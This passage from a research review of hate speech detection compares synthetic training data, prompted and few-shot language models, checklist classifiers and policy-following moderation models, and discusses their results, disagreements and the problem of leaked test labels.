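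Repetition adds no variety, so something else must have caused the improvement. The classifier may have needed more training. Casula and Tonelli trained each classifier for three passes over the data in batches of 32, which means about 39 updates to the model with 400 training posts and about 225 with 2,000 more. When the starting data was 500 of Founta and colleagues' tweets, generated posts raised the average by about 1 point and repetition raised it by almost nothing. Casula and Tonelli concluded that any benefit from generated posts is unreliable.

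Gains may depend on which group the hate speech targets. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) found that F1 rose by more than 10% with data augmentation for hate based on origin, religion and disability. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) reports that results can differ greatly between targets, and that simpler ways of adding data can work better than the latest language models.

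### Aiming at a particular gap

A generator fine-tuned on a narrow dataset tends to reproduce that dataset's topics. Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, avoided this by taking vocabulary from unlabelled posts in the domain where the classifier would be used. In their example, removing "Honda CRVs" and "boring" from "The problem with Honda CRVs is that they are boring" leaves a template for a complaint. Their program made such templates from tweets with negative emojis, filled them with hostile words and group names from the unlabelled posts, and labelled the results as hate.

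Average precision rose by up to 8%, 14% and 42% on three datasets, and flagging more posts can't explain those gains. However, the method can only produce hate speech that fits a template. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Nguyen, 2023) proposes a similar method that works across languages, using a handful of English examples to create Hindi and Vietnamese ones that keep the hateful sentiment but change the target.

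In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) set out to cover implicit hate and neglected groups. For each of 13 groups, they collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences, such as "there are hundreds of asian cultures", and made a matching set of toxic ones. They then gave GPT-3 several sentences from a set, and it generated similar ones. The dataset has 274,186 statements, about half of them meant to be toxic, with roughly equal numbers for each group. Only 1.8% contain a word from a list of profanities, so a classifier can't rely on swearing.

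For 14,174 of the statements, the team also steered GPT-3 towards text that a classifier would get wrong. They scored each possible next word w by

0.5 log p_LM(w | text so far) + 0.5 log p_C(wrong label | text so far and w)

where p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the word and p_C is the classifier's probability for the label opposite to the intended one. The first term keeps the text fluent and the second makes it deceptive. But the steering often changed the meaning too. Annotators judged only 40% of the steered statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 68% of the unsteered ones. The dataset takes its labels from the prompts, so many of its "toxic" statements are probably mislabelled.

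Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on these statements and tested them on three datasets of human-written posts. AUC, for which random scoring gives 0.5, rose by 0.07 to 0.19 for one classifier and by 0.05 to 0.09 for the other, but was still no higher than 0.71 on any of the three. On ToxiGen's own test statements, AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 and 0.93 respectively, so much of what the classifiers learned was evidently specific to GPT-3's statements.

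### Varying the imagined speaker

A language model given the same request many times tends to produce similar answers, so *PersonaHate* varies the imagined speaker. A retired bus driver and a trainee nurse might both speak warmly of immigrants, but they would probably mention different things.

The researchers assembled about 457,000 short character descriptions. GPT-4o inferred more than half of these from hateful posts on 4chan, an online forum, and the rest came from a general collection. They then picked 2,285 by repeatedly adding the description least like those already chosen. Eight language models wrote short monologues in which each character expressed positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. After removing refusals, the researchers had 791,283 texts.

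Six automated judges labelled every text. A text counted as hate if at least four of them agreed, and only 13.9% met that threshold. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group. Generating all the texts took 40 hours on a graphics processor and cost about $120 in fees, not counting the judges' fees, whereas Rahman and colleagues spent about $5,000 on 9,667 labelled tweets. In a check of 400 texts, the automated labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time.

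The researchers tested classifiers on HateXplain, Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the Measuring Hate Speech collection and HateBenchSet, a machine-written benchmark. They left out posts labelled offensive, which removed many of the hardest cases. DeBERTa-v3, a BERT-type model trained only on PersonaHate, averaged an F1 of 77.5. The public model from Vidgen and colleagues' project averaged 75.2, and Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model given only instructions, averaged 81.1.

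DeBERTa's lead over Vidgen and colleagues' model came entirely from the machine-written benchmark. On the three human-written datasets, DeBERTa averaged 73.7 and Vidgen and colleagues' model averaged 73.8. DeBERTa's result is still impressive because it had trained on no real posts, while the other model had trained on hundreds of thousands.

The researchers also fine-tuned existing classifiers on PersonaHate. Separating the human-written tests from the machine-written one changes the picture considerably.

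| Classifier | F1 on three human-written datasets, before → after | F1 on machine-written benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on online comments | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on online comments | 69.1 → 69.8 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| RoBERTa from *Learning from the Worst* | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on 13 merged datasets | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
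| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

The four models already trained on hate or toxicity data improved by 4 to 11 points on the machine-written posts, but their scores on the human-written ones changed by only −1 to +2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost 8 points on both. It had not been fine-tuned for this task before, so a similar number of human-written posts might have helped it just as much.

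Generated posts helped more with topics missing from the older data. The researchers generated 540 labelled texts about six subjects, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and fine-tuned three models on them. On a separate benchmark covering the same subjects, the three models' F1 scores rose from 63.2 to 69.9, from 61.1 to 72.7 and from 61.0 to 76.7. Some of the gain may come from a change in what counts as hate speech, because many definitions don't cover attacks on people for wearing masks or refusing vaccines. Developers also have to know about a new topic before they can request examples of it.

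*PersonaHate* also tests variety separately from size. DeBERTa's average F1 was 64.5 when trained on 2,000 texts about one group from one language model. With 2,000 texts about all 34 groups from all eight models, it was 72.6, about the same as with 10,000 texts about five groups from one model (72.4). This suggests that variety can make up for a fivefold difference in size. But the paper's text gives different averages, which put the gain at 2,000 texts at less than 2 points. The largest benefit it reports from covering more groups, 10.2 points, compares a set of 2,000 texts with one of 10,000. When both sets had 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 raised F1 by only 2.3 points.

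### Narrow style and wrong proportions

Posts written or generated for a dataset can also be narrow, since a few people or models produce all of them. Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators reused one sentence and changed only the group's name, which made the posts easy to classify, so the team banned such templates after the second round. Scores also dropped substantially when the test posts came from annotators whose writing was not in the training data. The larger gains on machine-written text in *ToxiGen* and *PersonaHate* also suggest that such posts are narrow.

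Generated text can have this problem even when it looks natural to readers. Annotators thought humans had written about 90% of a sample of ToxiGen's statements, yet the classifiers still learned patterns that helped far more on ToxiGen's statements than on real posts. PersonaHate's texts were easier to recognise as generated, with 59% passing as human.

Supporters reply that these posts are meant to add to real ones, not replace them. Vidgen and colleagues' results give this some support. On the fourth round's test posts, a model trained only on the first round's written posts had a macro-F1 of 52.4, one trained only on the older datasets had 60.9, and one trained on both had 63.4. Wullach and colleagues also got their 2021 gains by adding generated texts to real posts, but they did not check whether repeating the real posts would have worked as well.

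Mixing in real posts doesn't necessarily correct the proportions. Founta and colleagues' tweets are mostly a random sample, which makes them the most realistic test in Wullach and colleagues' experiments. On these tweets, the generated texts raised BERT's recall from 41.5% to 51.3% and lowered its precision from 65.3% to 60.9%. About 11% of the tweets were hateful, so the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged rose from roughly 2.7% to 4.1%. If only 0.7% of tweets were hateful, precision would fall from about 10% to 8%.

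Rewriting real posts can preserve their proportions. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, had a language model reword existing datasets, mainly so that researchers could share them without exposing the original posts. Classifiers trained on the reworded posts did about as well as those trained on the originals, sometimes better, and seemed to perform better on other datasets. Rewording may make classifiers less dependent on particular phrases, but the new posts are unlikely to cover groups that the originals never mention.

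## Whether large language models remove the need for labelled data

Zero-shot prompting needs no labelled training set. The developer sends a large language model a definition of hate speech, a post, and a question such as "Is this hate speech? Answer yes or no." If the model's probabilities for the two answers are available, the developer can turn them into a score and choose a threshold:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

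Prompting a large language model seems likely to avoid the failures of narrow data, because pretraining text covers far more groups, slang and events than any labelled dataset and was not collected by searching for a short list of hateful words. Prompting also makes the definition of hate speech easy to change. A platform that decides to protect men as a group can add a sentence to the prompt instead of collecting the new labels that a fine-tuned classifier would need.

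Pretraining text is uneven, with much more English than Amharic. Developers also train chat models to avoid harmful text, partly using people's judgements of what is harmful. A zero-shot classifier built on such a model therefore still depends on labels, which its user never sees, and its threshold for hate may differ from the user's.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuned classifiers mostly did better than prompted models on the random tweets in HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, two models from 2024 with 8 billion parameters each. On English tweets, Llama's average precision was 4.6% and Aya's was 3.5%, compared with 9.0% for the best open-source classifier and 10.1% for Perspective. But on Indian and Turkish tweets, both models beat the open-source classifiers, although not Perspective. Prompting may be most useful where the available classifiers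 are poor.

Newer large language models do much better on HateCheck and on recent Persian tweets, but GPT-5 scored far below a fine-tuned Llama model on Persian tweets from 2015.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) made a broader comparison in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They converted 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples, into questions and answers, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 on them. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. In five of the tasks, the model only has to decide whether a post is hateful, sexist, misogynistic or offensive. The table gives average scores, mostly macro-F1, for all 17 tasks and for those five.

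| Model | Labelled data used for fine-tuning | All 17 tasks | Five yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | none | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | all datasets except the one tested | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | only the dataset tested | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | all 36 datasets | 70.3 | 78.2 |

The model trained on all the data beat GPT-5 mini by 15 points over all 17 tasks, but by less than 4 on the yes-or-no tasks. Most of the other tasks require finer labels, such as the type of sexism or whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. The prompts contained no definitions or labelling guidelines, so GPT-5 mini had to infer each dataset's labelling criteria. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning those criteria. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise their zero-shot prompts, and GPT-5 mini is a small model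 from 2025, so a better prompt or a stronger model could narrow the gap.

On HatEval's main task, GPT-5 mini scored 66.8 with prompting alone, compared with 55.7 for Qwen3 fine-tuned on HatEval's training posts. HatEval's training and test posts differ more than they would under a random split, which should favour a model that was not trained on the training posts.

Training on labels from other datasets also raised Qwen3's score on the yes-or-no tasks from 67.4 to 73.2, nearly the level of GPT-5 mini, without any training examples from the dataset being tested. However, scores fell on 6 of the 17 tasks. Training on all the English data also made the model worse than zero-shot prompting at classifying posts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset largely avoided this problem.

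Prompted models tend to be weaker outside English. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested eight non-English languages and found that prompted models did worse than fine-tuned BERT-type models on most sets of real posts. It also found that each language often needs its own style of prompt. *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports that five families of models did well in English but much worse in Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrigna. Translating posts into English first may help. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) cites a study of three South Asian languages in which models did better on English translations than on the original text.

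### Adding a few examples to the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few labelled posts in the prompt before the post to be classified. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 on Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters). F1 rose from 0.67 without examples to 0.86 with them. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), few-shot language models beat every other type of model tested, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an F1 of 0.87 in English and 0.85 in Spanish. However, Edman and colleagues could not write a few-shot prompt that performed as well as their zero-shot one.

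A possible explanation is that models learn less from examples in a prompt than from examples in training. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reviews research showing that examples in a prompt can help even when some of their labels are wrong, because they also show the model what the posts look like and which answers are allowed. Models can also favour the label that is most common among the examples or the one that comes last. If a model already handles the format and the language well, a few examples may add little except these biases.

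A developer with more labelled posts can choose different examples for each new post. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar past decisions and gave them to two recent models, Jev and Laya, which accept written instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of free text. Jev generally separated harmful from harmless posts better with these examples, while Laya often only changed how many posts it flagged. In the tests on two older datasets, the past decisions came from the same dataset as the new post, so they probably shared its topics and search words. The gains might be smaller on posts from a new source.

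### Ten questions instead of one

*xList-Hate* combines prompting with a small amount of training. It works in three steps:

1. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post. They ask, for example, whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, threatens harm, or only quotes someone else's hate.
2. The ten answers become a row of ones and zeros. The model answers each question separately, without access to its other answers.
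3. A decision tree, which is a short series of if-then rules, turns the row into a verdict. The tree learns its rules from a labelled dataset.

The decision tree needs labels, but its only inputs are the answers to ten questions. None of the questions mentions hashtags or cooking shows, so the tree can't learn that either one predicts hate. It can still learn how strict a dataset's annotators were.

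The researchers tried this with eight language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the same models and several BERT-type models in the usual way. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on held-out posts from that dataset and on four others. The table gives AUC averaged over the eight language models. Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Training dataset | Checklist: same dataset | Checklist: other datasets | Fine-tuned: same dataset | Fine-tuned: other datasets | BERT: same dataset | BERT: other datasets |
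|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better than the checklist on held-out posts from the training dataset. On other datasets its advantage shrank or vanished, and the checklist did better in 8 of the 24 combinations of model and training dataset. None of those 8 involved training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three training datasets. This suggests that a restricted classifier such as the checklist is most useful when the training data is narrow, although three datasets are too few to be sure.

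*xList-Hate* puts more weight on relative AUC, which divides the score on another dataset by the score on the training dataset. The checklist usually wins by that measure, but the measure favours methods that score low on the training dataset. A developer who needs to classify new posts should care more about the absolute score.

BERT and the larger models were trained on the same labels, but BERT's AUC on other datasets was 0.13 to 0.17 lower, depending on the training dataset. Narrow labels evidently hurt performance less when a model has broader pretraining, though the larger models also differ from BERT in size and design.

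Direct prompting of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model gave an average AUC of 0.79 on the four datasets other than Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist trained on Measuring Hate Speech reached 0.90 and the fine-tuned model 0.91. The checklist's gain over direct prompting may not come from splitting up the question, because the checklist prompts also included explanations and worked examples, while the direct prompt had no examples. A fairer comparison would put the same explanations and examples into a single prompt.

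The method takes a lot of computing power. The Mistral model took 1.24 seconds per post to answer all ten questions on one workstation graphics card, or about 70,000 posts a day. Classifying all 51 million English tweets from the single day that HateDay covers would take about 730 such cards to finish within a day.

### Models that apply a supplied policy

Some companies now fine-tune language models to follow whatever policy the user supplies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did this by training a 9-billion-parameter model on policies that contradict each other. One policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The correct label for a post then depends on the policy, so the model has to use the policy text and can't rely on a general sense of what looks hateful.

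On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Both scored 84% on Ethos, an outside dataset. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have fixed policies, scored 83% and 82% on Ethos, so the ability to follow a new policy made little difference on that test. The tests covered only US English, and GPT-4o was an old model when the paper appeared.

CoPE reduces human labelling but does not remove it. The team wrote each policy in two wordings, used a GPT-4-based system to label posts under both, and checked by hand only the posts whose labels differed. This is an efficient way to find unclear wording. But if the system misread a dialect or a local slur the same way under both wordings, the labels would match and nobody would check them.

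OpenAI has released two models of this kind, and its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and must be right about all of them. The larger model managed this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger general model. Accuracy on each policy separately can be much higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for about 47% of texts.

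OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for new or changing harms and for developers with too few samples to train a good classifier. The technical report adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform them.

A written policy also works only if the model applies it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one criterion at a time, such as harsh wording or harmful intent. On comments from Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 recognised 94% of those with harsh wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 91% and 25%. Both models also flagged many mild comments under the wording criterion.

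The reference labels came from applying fixed rules to GPT-4.1's ratings, so some of the apparent misses may be GPT-4.1's errors. Results also varied a lot by dataset, and GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of the texts with harmful intent in an OpenAI collection. Still, changing the instructions evidently does not always change the answers as intended.

### How far models disagree

A platform that prompts a model instead of training a classifier also has to choose which model to use. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on about 1.3 million sentences, made by inserting the names of 125 groups, including slurs, into the same hateful, neutral and positive phrases. On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service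 averaged 0.42 and Mistral's averaged 0.94.

These averages exaggerate the disagreement, because the systems use different scales. Judging from the results, Mistral's service flagged text above a score of about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so an average of 0.42 from OpenAI's service was around the level at which it flagged text. But different scales can't explain why the systems ranked groups differently. Most gave "Christians" a higher score than "woke people", and the gap was 0.40 for OpenAI's service but 0.03 for Mistral's.

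The systems disagreed more sharply about positive sentences containing slurs. For sentences that paired racial slurs for Black people with praise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Which scores are right depends on who is speaking and which policy applies.

Across all systems, average scores were highest for hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and lower for class, age and education. Hate speech datasets have a similar imbalance, so the models may lack examples of hate based on class, age and education. But many definitions of hate speech don't cover class or education, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition, so the experiment can't show whether the lower scores come from a gap in the data or a difference in definition. The systems date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer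 ones may agree more with each other.

*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, found that models had more difficulty with posts the moderators disagreed about.

### What labelled data is still for

Prompting can replace much of the labelled data that developers once needed for training, at least in English and for broad yes-or-no decisions. They still need labels for several other purposes.

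Labelled data is still useful for training smaller, faster classifiers. OpenAI describes its policy-following models as too slow and computationally demanding to run on all of a platform's content. Internally, it uses small classifiers to decide which posts a larger model should assess. A post that the small classifier misses never reaches the large model, so gaps in the small classifier's training data still matter. A language model can label or write training posts for the small classifier, but it may pass on its own errors.

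Labelled data is also needed to teach models local and in-group meanings. Chance and Chang found that general-purpose models had no consistent advantage over specialised moderation models on reclaimed slurs. Such errors can go unnoticed. The checklist in *xList-Hate* flagged a post containing a variant of the n-word. Human annotators had labelled the post as not hateful, which the researchers call a clear mistake. But the post seems to be in African American English, where that variant is often a casual word for people, so the annotators may well have been right. Labels from people who know the dialect are the best way to settle such cases.

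Developers also need labels to set a threshold and measure errors, which can take more labels than training. If a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts, a developer needs about 61 hateful posts to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, finding that many means labelling about 8,800 random posts. By comparison, Kirk and colleagues needed at most 300 labels in their simulations to train a model to 90% of its full score. Developers can reduce the work of evaluation by labelling more of the posts that the classifier scores highly and weighting the results to correct for this.

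The test posts should also be new. Most public hate speech datasets have been online for years, and HateDay's labelled tweets are available for download. A language model may have been pretrained on both the posts and their labels, and could then reproduce a memorised label instead of classifying the post. Edman and colleagues warn that this could have considerably affected their scores. It can inflate the results of both fine-tuned and prompted models, since both start from the same kind of pretraining.

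Leaked labels don't guarantee a high score. HateXplain had been public for years when GPT-5 mini scored only 40.8 on its three-way labels. But a low score on one dataset doesn't rule out leakage as the reason for a high score on another, and outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. Testing on a random sample of posts written after the model's training ended avoids this problem, and also measures how well the model handles current topics and slang.
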